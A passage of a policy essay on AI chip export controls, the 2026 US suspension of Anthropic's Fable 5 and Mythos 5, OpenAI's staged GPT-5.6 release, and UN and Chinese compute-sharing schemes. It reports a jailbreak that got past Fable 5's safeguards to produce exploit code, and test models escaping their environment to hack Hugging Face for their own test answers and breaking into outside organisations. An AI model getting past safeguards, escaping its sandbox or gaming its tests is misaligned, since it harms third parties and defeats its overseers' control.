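Brazil complains instead that its inclusion is unexplained. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, writes that the rule names no Brazilian company and gives no evidence of diversion in Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) also finds no explanation and says the likeliest reason is a project at the port of Pecém in the north-east, where TikTok plans a data centre. TikTok's Chinese origins would explain the concern, but much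 of its computing goes into recommendations, which the first part of the rule exempts.

Queiroz mainly objects to unequal treatment. A Brazilian company that wants chips for a data centre in Brazil needs a licence from Washington, while an American company building one there does not. The Brazilian government had just introduced tax incentives to attract data centres, and foreign companies may now benefit most from them. Brazil had a vote at the ITU when it protested there about a rule that favoured whoever came first, but it has no vote on US export controls.

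The licence requirement could also delay a public supercomputer. Brazil plans to spend about one billion reais on it, and it may need thousands of advanced chips. If it needed 5,000 H100s, they would take about nineteen months to do 10²⁶ operations at 40% of top speed, provided researchers used them for nothing else. Under the Diffusion Rule, the purchase would have used a tenth of Brazil's quota, and the bureau would normally have approved it. Now, as Queiroz notes, Washington can authorise or refuse such purchases on its own security and foreign-policy criteria.

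### Safety, or rationed development

The case for the controls depends on what the most capable models can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's Diffusion Rule cited US intelligence assessments that advanced AI could help non-experts develop chemical and biological weapons and support cyberattacks. Only large clusters can train such models, and governments can count chips much more easily than police software. The bureau hoped that letting the largest clusters spread in stages would give developers time to understand each generation of models and add safeguards before the next one spread.

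The Cairo Review gives a version of this argument before criticising it. In that version, American developers have time to work on preventing harm if the United States is a few years ahead, but would cut corners in a closer race. This assumes that developers will use their lead to work on safety. The export rules don't require them to, since the rules restrict foreign buyers and leave American developers free to train models as quickly as they like.

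The essay's case against the controls draws on three philosophers. Aaron James holds that trade is fair only if everyone in it has a fair chance to gain. The essay compares chip controls with strict patent rules, which burden developing countries more than rich ones. Laura Valentini holds that an economic system that coerces people must be justifiable to them. Charles Beitz argues that countries that depend on one another owe each other a fair distribution of the resources they all need.

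Defenders of the controls can answer Beitz that chips, unlike orbits, are manufactured goods, and that the companies that paid to develop them owe nobody a share. This answer is weaker because the companies are not the ones refusing. Nvidia wants to sell the chips, which are made in Taiwan, and buyers in Malaysia and Brazil want to buy them. The United States can block the sale because the manufacturer uses American technology. The latecomers' complaint is then mainly that a government outside the transaction is stopping it, rather than that they are being denied a gift.

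The Cairo Review concedes that security concerns are real but objects to weighing them against fairness, because some claims of justice may be too strict to trade off. I don't think this settles much, because a government that believed a computing cluster would help someone build a biological weapon could reasonably refuse it to a poor country, and a claim of fairness would not make the risk acceptable.

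A more useful test is whether each restriction matches the danger it is supposed to prevent. The 760-chip limit on remote access does fairly well, because it applies to particular customers and leaves room for ordinary use. The Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders also did well, though it excluded purchases through distributors, which small buyers often use. The exemption for American companies is harder to defend on safety grounds alone. It has no size limit, so an American company can build a cluster in Brazil large enough to train a frontier model while a Brazilian university must apply for a licence to buy far fewer chips. The bureau could say that American owners are subject to American courts and that their monthly reports make diversion easier to detect. A Brazilian buyer willing to file the same reports and admit inspectors could offer much of that assurance, but the exemption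 depends on where the parent company has its headquarters.

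## Restrictions on access to frontier models in 2026

A Brazilian university that needs US government permission to import chips can still pay an American company for access to a frontier model over the internet. The Diffusion Rule of 2025 did not restrict such use. In June 2026, however, the US government applied export controls to two finished models, and their developer had to withdraw them worldwide for 18 days.

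### Why a model is easier to withhold than a chip

American officials can refuse further shipments of chips, but a chip that has already reached Kuala Lumpur keeps working. A closed model, whose developer keeps the parameters private, stays in data centres that the developer owns or rents. Customers use it by sending requests, and the developer can cut off their access within hours.

Restricting access to a model requires no customs checks, because no goods cross a border that could be inspected or smuggled. Customers can still lie about who or where they are, so a partial ban depends on identity checks. Chip controls hold a country back slowly, because the chips it already has keep working, while a customer cut off from a model loses it the same day. The damage from losing a model also ends sooner, because the developer can restore access at once, whereas a country cannot quickly make up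 for two years without new chips.

The Diffusion Rule put 18 allies in a favoured group. The June order exempted no allies, and it also applied to people inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology counts as an export, so a control on a model can apply to a French engineer in California.

### The executive order of 2 June

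In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Information reports that Anthropic shared it with selected partners instead of releasing it to the public. The announcement led to an executive order, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank.

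President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they select together with the government.

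The order does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so an organisation that the government and the developer leave off the list of partners cannot use the order to get on it. The order directs officials to help some American organisations, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It has no equivalent provision for hospitals or banks abroad.

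### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only approved organisations in the Project Glasswing programme could use it, for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the US government requiring it to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported the shutdown that night.

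The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic later learned that the concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. When they used it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

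Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three weaker models found the same flaws and that all eight other models tested reproduced the exploit. The three included Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with access to those models could check it. If the result is right, the order did not keep the demonstrated ability away from anyone. The government may still have worried that a user who could get past the safeguards once would later reach the stronger abilities behind them. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked those abilities broadly, though it expected someone eventually would.

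### How access came back

Anthropic had little formal recourse. American export law exempts most licensing decisions from the court review that normally applies to government agencies, although a company can still raise constitutional objections. Customers had no part in the matter. Anthropic complied, publicly argued that the government had misunderstood the evidence, and negotiated.

Within two weeks the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it refused more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside its testers and a significant amount of compute for its research, much more than a smaller developer could have offered.

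On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, the first to regain access. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach forbidden users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned for users everywhere on 1 July. Exporting Mythos 5 no longer required a licence, but Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other American and foreign partners.

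### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone in late June, and had shown them to the government in advance. On 26 June it announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the group had about 20 members and the government had to approve each one. OpenAI put it more mildly, writing that it had told the government which partners were taking part.

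DW, the German broadcaster, attributes the delay to officials' concern that foreign armies or intelligence services could use such models to find flaws in software. In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. OpenAI also objected to making the process permanent, arguing that it kept the best tools from users, security teams and partners around the world. On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the model would become generally available the next day, 13 days after its limited release. A White House official denied having cleared it, telling Axios that "no such permission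 is required or granted".

### Licensing without a licence

Conner, in the Center for American Progress article, does not accept that denial. He concedes that no single step creates a licensing system, but argues that the steps together amount to one. The government sets a standard, helps choose the early users and influences the date of release. After 12 June, every developer also knew what could happen to a company that released a model the government was worried about. Critics on the right reached a similar view early on. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited release, calls the programme a de facto involuntary licensing system.

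The comparison with licensing fits how developers now have to behave, but an ordinary licensing system publishes its criteria, and an applicant who fails can learn why. The administration says it finished its voluntary framework on 1 August but has disclosed neither its contents nor its legal basis, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). Allen's organisation, Protect Democracy, sued four government offices on 1 September to obtain the framework.

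Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simple threshold of compute or capability, so that developers know when a review applies. Foreign customers could then also tell which products might become unavailable. The Diffusion Rule's quotas were at least public, but a government in Jakarta or Nairobi has no published figure or condition that it could try to meet to get access to models.

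### Who gets the version with fewer safeguards

Companies had begun to restrict access before the government did. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which an older model then answers instead. Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards* reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, a figure from before Anthropic added the stricter classifier. But the classifiers target security work, so an engineer testing a hospital's network in Nairobi would be blocked constantly and would need Mythos 5 to do the job properly.

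Anthropic chooses who gets Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government. It opened Project Glasswing to European organisations on 2 June, about two months after the first partners began using Mythos. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write in *Access is Not Safety*, an article published by Uppsala University, that two of the European organisations, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, got Mythos 5. But Anthropic released that model a week after 2 June, so both probably began with an earlier version.

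Britain had a different kind of access. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had skilled testers to offer the developer and helped to examine Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI listed in its announcements any criteria that a foreign organisation could use to tell whether it qualified, and a country with no such institute and no place in a Western alliance has no obvious way to get access.

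OpenAI also varies access with the risk it sees in a customer, and it reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger its checks. Some limits are unrelated to safety. OpenAI planned to offer GPT-5.6 Sol on a faster type of chip in July, but only to selected customers until it had more capacity.

### Europe's charge of dependence

Two days after the withdrawal, the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 companies and researchers through 13 national associations, demanded an emergency summit. In *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), the forum complains that Europeans had no warning, right of appeal or veto, and warns that access to the best models could come to depend on citizenship. It wants governments to triple public investment in European models, check how far public bodies depend on foreign AI, and favour European suppliers in procurement.

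The forum's members would gain from all this, and the press release overstates the danger when it warns that hospitals and energy providers could lose their AI systems at any moment. The June order covered two models that had been on sale for three days, so a hospital using an older one would not have been affected. But nothing in the legal reasoning limited the order to new models. The Indian company Tata Consultancy Services, for example, has arranged to give Anthropic's models to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, and a wider order could have cut off most of them overnight.

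The warning about citizenship was partly right. Anthropic shut out Americans as well, but only because it could not tell them apart from foreigners. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider controls that establish their users' nationality. If developers build such controls, the next order could cut off foreigners alone. The government would then face fewer complaints from American customers, whose objections probably helped to keep this shutdown short.

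### A partnership of middle powers

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write about Sweden, but their argument applies to any rich country that cannot build a frontier model alone. Such a country can adopt foreign models and depend on the governments that control them, or limit its use of them and fall behind economically and militarily. They propose that several mid-sized economies pool their chips, electricity, researchers and data to build models together. Members would be sure of access to those models and have a say in how the partnership trains them.

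Chips and electricity used to be the hardest things to pool. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results many times a minute, so they have to be close together. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then combine what the copies have learned. The sites exchange far less data, so data centres in Sweden and Spain could work on the same model. Nobody has yet demonstrated the newest of these methods at the scale of the largest models.

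Distributed training does not increase the supply of chips. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey put Europe's working AI compute at about a tenth of America's and expect a large gap until at least 2030. Epoch AI's figures on smuggling and national shares imply a world total of very roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, of which Europe would have about 1.4 million. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, which a country's whole quota under the Diffusion Rule could complete in two months, would take about 4% of Europe's total. A run ten times larger would take more than a third, but European companies are already using those chips for other things, and American cloud companies own many of them.

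The partnership would therefore still depend on American technology, but a cutoff would be less abrupt. If Washington blocked exports of new chips, members could keep running their existing models on chips they already owned. The proposal offers much less to countries with little compute to contribute. They could join as customers or junior members, probably with little say over the models.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

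Open-weight models are a cheaper way around these restrictions for most latecomers, and the best of them are Chinese. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in four bits (half a byte), takes up 500 gigabytes. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, 80 per chip, which is enough to hold the model and serve a modest number of users. At the 2022 price the chips would cost about $272,000, which a ministry or large university in most countries could afford. Once the buyer has copied the parameters, no government can switch the model off remotely.

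*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), which the risk-analysis company RANE published three days after OpenAI's limited release, warns that American restrictions could help Chinese developers win foreign markets. Both restrictions ended within weeks, so they probably did not move many customers by themselves, but they gave customers a reason to keep an alternative ready. A country that switches to Chinese models still depends on their developers, who can stop publishing new versions and leave it with outdated ones.

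Substitution also weakens the safety case for restricting American models. Fable 5's classifiers run on Anthropic's servers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without such checks and retrain it to remove refusals. A foreign user who switches from a restricted American model to an open-weight one may therefore get a somewhat weaker model with no safeguards. The strength of this objection depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the tasks in the Amazon report, but that is weak evidence of how the two compare on the harder attacks that worry governments most.

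The US government has few ways to restrict open-weight models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its parameters, so export controls work only at certain points before publication. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) adds that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little legal room to regulate such models at home. American officials are considering restrictions on open models anyway, according to Leicht's *Locked Down*. Restricting only American open models would leave the market to Chinese ones.

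### The safety case and the single decision-maker

The argument for staged access is strongest when it comes to hacking. A model that finds software flaws quickly is useful to both attackers and defenders, but if defenders get it a few weeks earlier, they can fix flaws before attackers learn of them. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at this work. The executive order sets up a clearinghouse to distribute the fixes.

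Foreign users benefit when early testers repair a browser or an operating system used worldwide. They benefit much less if the flaw is in their own tax system or electricity grid, because none of the early testers is checking those systems. Defenders left out of the first stage get the model at the same time as attackers. This is a safety reason, separate from fairness, to admit foreign defenders early.

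The order of 12 June was poorly matched to the danger. The jailbreak would have worked for an American criminal as well as for a foreign spy, yet the order applied only to foreigners, including Anthropic employees who may have worked on the safeguards. This may be because export law let officials restrict access for foreigners but gave them no equivalent power over everyone else. Rasser (2026) argues for intermediate steps in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. For instance, officials could have asked Anthropic to block the reported technique within a few days while the model stayed available.

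Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubts that safety was the real motive. The timing fits that suspicion, since Anthropic and the administration had been fighting for months over military uses of the company's models. But officials then asked for a delay from OpenAI too, though they had no such dispute with it, and they lifted the order once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. Both facts suggest that at least some of the safety concern was genuine.

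Rules about who may buy a finished model also do nothing to prevent accidents before its release. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their own test. Anthropic then found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations during testing. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey conclude that countries need influence over training and testing as well as access. A partnership of their own would give its members that influence, though the two concede it would not automatically be more careful.

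Anthropic, Transformer and the Center for American Progress all accept that a government should be able to block a dangerous model, but they disagree with the administration about procedure. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. These changes would help customers everywhere by making sudden cut-offs less likely, but Congress and the courts answer to Americans, not to foreign customers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes decisions about who may use these models as moving from open politics into national security, where foreign governments have even less influence.

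In a later article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, even Britain's institute could lose the chance to test American models before release.

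## Shared compute for countries without it

A partnership of middle powers would do little for a country that has no chips to contribute. Such a country depends on what others offer, and since 2024 the UN, China and several donors have offered help with AI. Governments once made a much stronger promise of this kind by treaty, covering deep-seabed minerals.

### The seabed precedent

Lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on the ocean floor four to six kilometres down, most famously between Hawaii and Mexico. In the 1970s, only companies from a few industrial countries seemed able to mine them. Developing countries argued that the seabed beyond national limits belonged to everyone, and they won detailed rules based on that principle in the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea.

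Under these rules, a company that wanted a site applied to a new body, the International Seabed Authority. The company had to survey an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then chose one part and reserved it for developing countries or for the Enterprise, an international mining company that would belong to the Authority. The company did not know which part it would lose, so it had reason to divide the area fairly, and latecomers received a site that the company had paid to survey.

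The convention also provided for money and machinery, since a site is of little use without them. Member states had to finance the Enterprise's first mine. If the Enterprise could not buy mining technology on the open market, the companies with contracts had to supply theirs on fair commercial terms. A developing country that worked a reserved site could claim technology on the same basis.

The United States voted against the convention, and Britain and West Germany did not sign it. Most other industrial states signed but put off ratifying. They objected to the technology duty, the limits on production and their weak voting position in the Authority. By 1993 enough countries had ratified for the convention to take effect, but almost all of them were developing countries that could not pay for the Enterprise or mine the seabed.

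In July 1994 governments agreed to drop the technology duty and the obligation to finance the Enterprise, which could now start only through joint ventures. They also gave groups of industrial states the power to block decisions in the Authority's council. The reserved sites remained, but the company that gave up a site got the first chance to work it jointly with the Enterprise. Most industrial states then joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement but has never ratified it.

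By the end of 2025 nobody, including the Enterprise, had mined the international seabed commercially. Companies had lifted test loads, including about 3,000 tonnes in a 2022 trial, and governments were still negotiating the rules for commercial mining. Low metal prices and the difficulty of the work explain much of the delay, so the treaty is not the only cause.

Latecomers did use the reserved sites, but mostly as Tonga used its orbital slots, by giving foreign companies access to them. Nauru and Tonga each sponsored a company to explore a reserved site, and both companies now belong to a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. In April 2025 it applied to the US government for permission to mine under a 1980 American law, bypassing the Authority.

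The latecomers' demand for technology therefore left them without the industrial states' participation for twelve years and brought them no technology. The reserved sites lasted because they cost the established companies much less.

### The UN's proposed fund

No treaty entitles anyone to a share of AI compute. The closest equivalent is the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding framework that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in September 2024. Governments used it to ask Secretary-General António Guterres for ways to fund AI capacity in poorer countries through voluntary contributions.

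Guterres responded in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which proposed a Global Fund for AI, starting with $1 billion to $3 billion. Within two to four years, the fund would bring the least equipped countries up to a minimum that includes some computing power, data, trained people and the ability to reuse existing models. The minimum would be of similar size in each country at first, much like the 800 MHz that every state received in the 1988 orbital plan.

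The fund would serve countries in the lowest two of five tiers of AI capacity. Most of these are probably among the 92 states that the UN classes as least developed, landlocked or small islands. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients' representatives would guide the fund, and independent technical panels would assess projects.

To raise money, Guterres suggested that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower. He cited the airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. But governments imposed that charge on passengers, and it took almost two decades to raise an amount within the AI fund's intended starting range.

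The UN's tracker for the compact, *Objective 5.9*, marks the request for financing options as completed because Guterres submitted his report, but the money has not followed. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a fund, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN Geneva (2026). UN India lists affordable computing power, skills and data among the things the fund would pay for. In July, Guterres was still promising to present recommendations soon, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

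The fund was still only a proposal in September (Schoemaker, 2026, *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*). The new Secretary-General, who takes office on 1 January 2027, could revive the fund or drop it, and so could governments when they review the compact later that year.

Even the full $3 billion would be modest, equal to about 26 hours of capital spending on AI, which is close to $1 trillion a year. Divided among 92 countries, it comes to $33 million each, enough for about 960 chips at the 2022 price if a country spent it all on chips, or about 240 if it spent a quarter.

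### The Geneva dialogue

In the compact, governments also promised a global discussion of AI governance. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 UN members invited alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. Guterres asked for "locked-in access" to AI for developing countries, according to allAfrica (2026), but the session had no power to allocate money or chips.

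It did produce useful evidence of what governments want. In the months beforehand, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The ranking is a rough guide because contributors to such consultations choose to take part, but it suggests that a safety agreement that offered no capacity would interest campaigners more than governments.

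Uruguay, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, told the session that the next divide "will increasingly be about access to the capacity to shape technology". Two networks of civil-society groups went further in a joint statement, asking for investment in global public compute and for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate treaties under which rich countries carry more of the burden (summarised in Association for Progressive Communications, *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026).

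The Geneva session made no progress on either request. Governments will hold a second session in New York in May 2027, and the dialogue has no mandate beyond that. In the same week as the Geneva session, the ITU convened a new commission of about 44 members, including the leaders of Rwanda, Nigeria and Togo and the chief executives of Nvidia and Amazon. Its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people without an internet connection, for whom access to chips is not yet the main problem.

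### China's organisation

On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body based in the city. The signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, along with Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

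Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), and Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). According to a blogger's account of a ministry briefing, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026), China became the first to ratify the agreement in November, and its foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, one more than the 37 signatures reported in July. The ministry also said that China would now work on getting the organisation into physical operation, so it was not yet running.

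The day after the first signing, President Xi Jinping announced that over the next five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars and give 30 countries the use of a Chinese weather-warning system. China will also set up centres for applying AI with the African Union and five other regional groups. Shared equally among some 130 developing countries, the training places come to fewer than eight a year for each. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) mentions no chips or computing hours in its account of the speech.

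An action plan that Chinese government departments published the same day does cover compute in general terms, calling for "more inclusive intelligent computing services" (Xinhua, *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development*, 2026). Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) treats the plan as the organisation's to-do list, although the plan does not name the organisation.

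China may have good reason to be vague. It has about a tenth of the world's compute, American rules limit which chips it can import, and its own companies want all they can get. Giving away open-weight models is much cheaper than sharing compute. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at Trivium, argues in DigiChina's *Forum* that China wants developing countries to use its AI products, and that they may accept because American frontier models are too expensive. She also notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies have not done very well.

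The United States has a rival group, Pax Silica, which coordinates supply chains for chips and minerals. It had 24 signatories after its June summit. Its first grants, of $1 million to $50 million, will pay for a system to verify and speed up shipments, starting with Panama's ports. They do not pay for compute. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, so a latecomer does not have to choose between them.

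### Promised money and working machines

Regional and philanthropic schemes vary widely in size and in how certain their funding is. In early 2025 a summit on AI in Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund. Guterres welcomed it in his report but warned that some recent announcements did not identify a source of funding, and that many funds cover only one country or region. He noted that even if the African fund reached all 54 African states, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere could be left out.

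At a panel discussion in June 2025, a Canadian official announced $10 million for a shared compute network backed by Canada's development research centre and the British foreign ministry (Digital Watch, *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*, 2025).

| Scheme | Sum | Status | Chips it could buy at $34,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| African AI fund | $60 billion | Summit resolution, 2025 | 1,800,000 |
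| UN fund, upper figure | $3 billion | Proposal | 88,000 |
| UN fund, lower figure | $1 billion | Proposal | 29,000 |
| Canadian and British network | $10 million | Commitment | 290 |

The last column assumes that each scheme spends all its money on chips, which none of them plans to do. On that assumption, the African fund would buy chips equal to about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and the only scheme with committed money would buy less compute than one university cluster has.

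Some governments have built working pools of shared compute, but only for users in their own countries. By late 2025 India's government had signed up private companies to provide about 38,000 chips, which Indian start-ups, universities and public bodies could rent for a subsidised 65 rupees or so an hour, less than a dollar. India had therefore already shown what a public pool could do for domestic users when it hosted the summit in New Delhi.

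LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, is a better model for sharing between countries. The European Union paid for about half of it, and eleven countries, including Estonia and Iceland, paid for the rest. Researchers from across Europe compete for half of the computing time, and reviewers judge their projects. The eleven countries divide the other half in proportion to what they paid. Estonia could hardly have justified a machine of that size alone. The formula would suit poor countries less well, because a member that pays nothing gets no guaranteed time.

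### Local chips, pooled chips or finished models

People who want to help latecomers disagree about what to give them. One side wants to install chips in the latecomers' own countries. Elena Estavillo Flores, a former Mexican telecommunications regulator on the panel that Digital Watch recorded, argued that people in poorer regions already find inventive solutions with very little, and could do more with better infrastructure. Local machines also let countries keep sensitive data within their borders, and the people who maintain them gain skills.

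Fabro Steibel, who runs a Brazilian technology institute, told the same panel that a country doesn't need its own computing capacity as long as it has access. He said Brazil has 1% of the world's data centres and 0.2% of its computing power. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI favoured getting AI to people quickly through services they already use, such as WhatsApp, while slower building work continues. OpenAI sells AI services, but a clinic that needs a translation tool this year will gain more from her suggestion than from a data centre due in 2030.

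The cost of idle chips counts against small local centres. A chip bought for $34,000 and kept for four years costs about 97 cents for every hour of its life, whether or not anyone uses it. The fewer hours people use it, the more each useful hour costs:

| Share of hours in use | Purchase cost per hour used |
|---|---|
| 90% | $1.08 |
| 50% | $1.94 |
| 20% | $4.85 |
| 10% | $9.70 |

A national centre with a few dozen trained users will probably rank near the bottom of this table, at least at first. A centre that serves ten countries has more users, and when one country's researchers are on holiday, others can use the computers. Levy gave poor countries similar advice about satellites in the 1980s.

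At this scale, the cost of electricity matters less than the cost of idle chips. With cooling and supporting equipment, a chip draws perhaps 1.4 kilowatts. That costs about 21 cents an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 56 cents if a diesel generator supplies the power at 40 cents. Power cuts do more harm, because the chips sit idle while their purchase cost still has to be covered. A thousand chips need about 1.4 megawatts, which even a small grid can usually provide, but a cluster of 100,000 would need 140 megawatts, which would strain many African grids.

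Countries can share chips more easily than skills. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. A strategy doesn't guarantee action, but a government without one has probably not decided who would use a cluster or who would pay its engineers.

Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) find in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a UN University report, that an openly licensed model can still be out of reach for people without the computing power and expertise to run it. They recommend a public strategy for access to compute that covers adapting and running models as well as developing them. A country with 240 chips could do much of this. In servers of eight, the chips could run thirty copies of a trillion-parameter open-weight model, enough for ministries and universities but not for a whole population.

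Guterres's report recommends that the least equipped countries combine a small amount of local compute with cloud services, which suits their budgets. But a foreign supplier can withdraw the cloud services, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. Schoemaker calls compute that arrives on terms the recipient cannot set "dependency with better access". A regional centre owned by its users would reduce that dependence, but it would still need imported chips every few years.

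Steibel proposes that countries buy compute together through an alliance modelled on Gavi, which since 2000 has pooled money from governments and foundations to buy vaccines for poor countries. One group would raise the money, another would decide what to buy and a third would share out the compute. Alisson O'Beirne, the Canadian official on the panel, agreed that countries negotiate better together than alone.

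The comparison has a weakness. Gavi buys more than a third of the world's vaccines, by Steibel's figure, and manufacturers want its business, while a UN fund that spent $3 billion over two years would account for about 0.15% of AI capital spending. The fund could save on administration and get the discounts of a medium-sized customer, but it could not persuade TSMC to build another factory. Nvidia already sells everything it can make, so the alliance would need a supplier willing to reserve chips for it or a government willing to require a supplier to do so.

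### Safety conditions on the offers

None of the main offers requires much of recipients on safety. Guterres's proposal includes public reporting on results and respect for human rights, and donated resources should fit "shared normative commitments". Recipients would not have to test models, report large training runs or admit inspectors. Xi said AI must always stay under human control, and WAICO's founding agreement sets a goal of AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but China attached no such terms to the training places or the weather system. The nuclear fuel bank, by contrast, serves only countries that accept full inspections.

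The small amounts of compute involved partly justify this. A country that spent its whole share of the UN fund on chips could buy 960 H100s, which would need more than eight years to do the 10²⁶ operations at which American rules began to treat a model as dangerous. Misuse of existing open-weight models is a more realistic worry, and the Asian Development Bank warns in its foreword to the UN University report that requiring full openness could increase it. But anyone with $272,000 can already run such a model, so a subsidised centre adds little to the danger, especially if it knows who its users are.

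The strictest conditions come from American export controls, which apply to shared compute whoever pays for it. Some of the countries the UN fund is meant for, such as Haiti and Somalia, have been under US arms embargoes. A shared centre that bought American chips would need a licence if it gave companies from those countries more than 760 H100s' worth of computing in total. WAICO would face the same limit with Russia, Iran and Sudan. American officials could exempt centres that serve only public research and keep records of use, probably with very little risk to safety.

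Recipients' objections to safety rules have mainly been objections to early regulation in general. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said at the Shanghai conference that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning". He thought countries should be able to take part in the AI economy first. The civil-society networks at Geneva wanted more rules for the companies. Guterres tried to connect the two sides by arguing that "safety travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test it. A poor country could then rely on tests done elsewhere instead of paying for its own.

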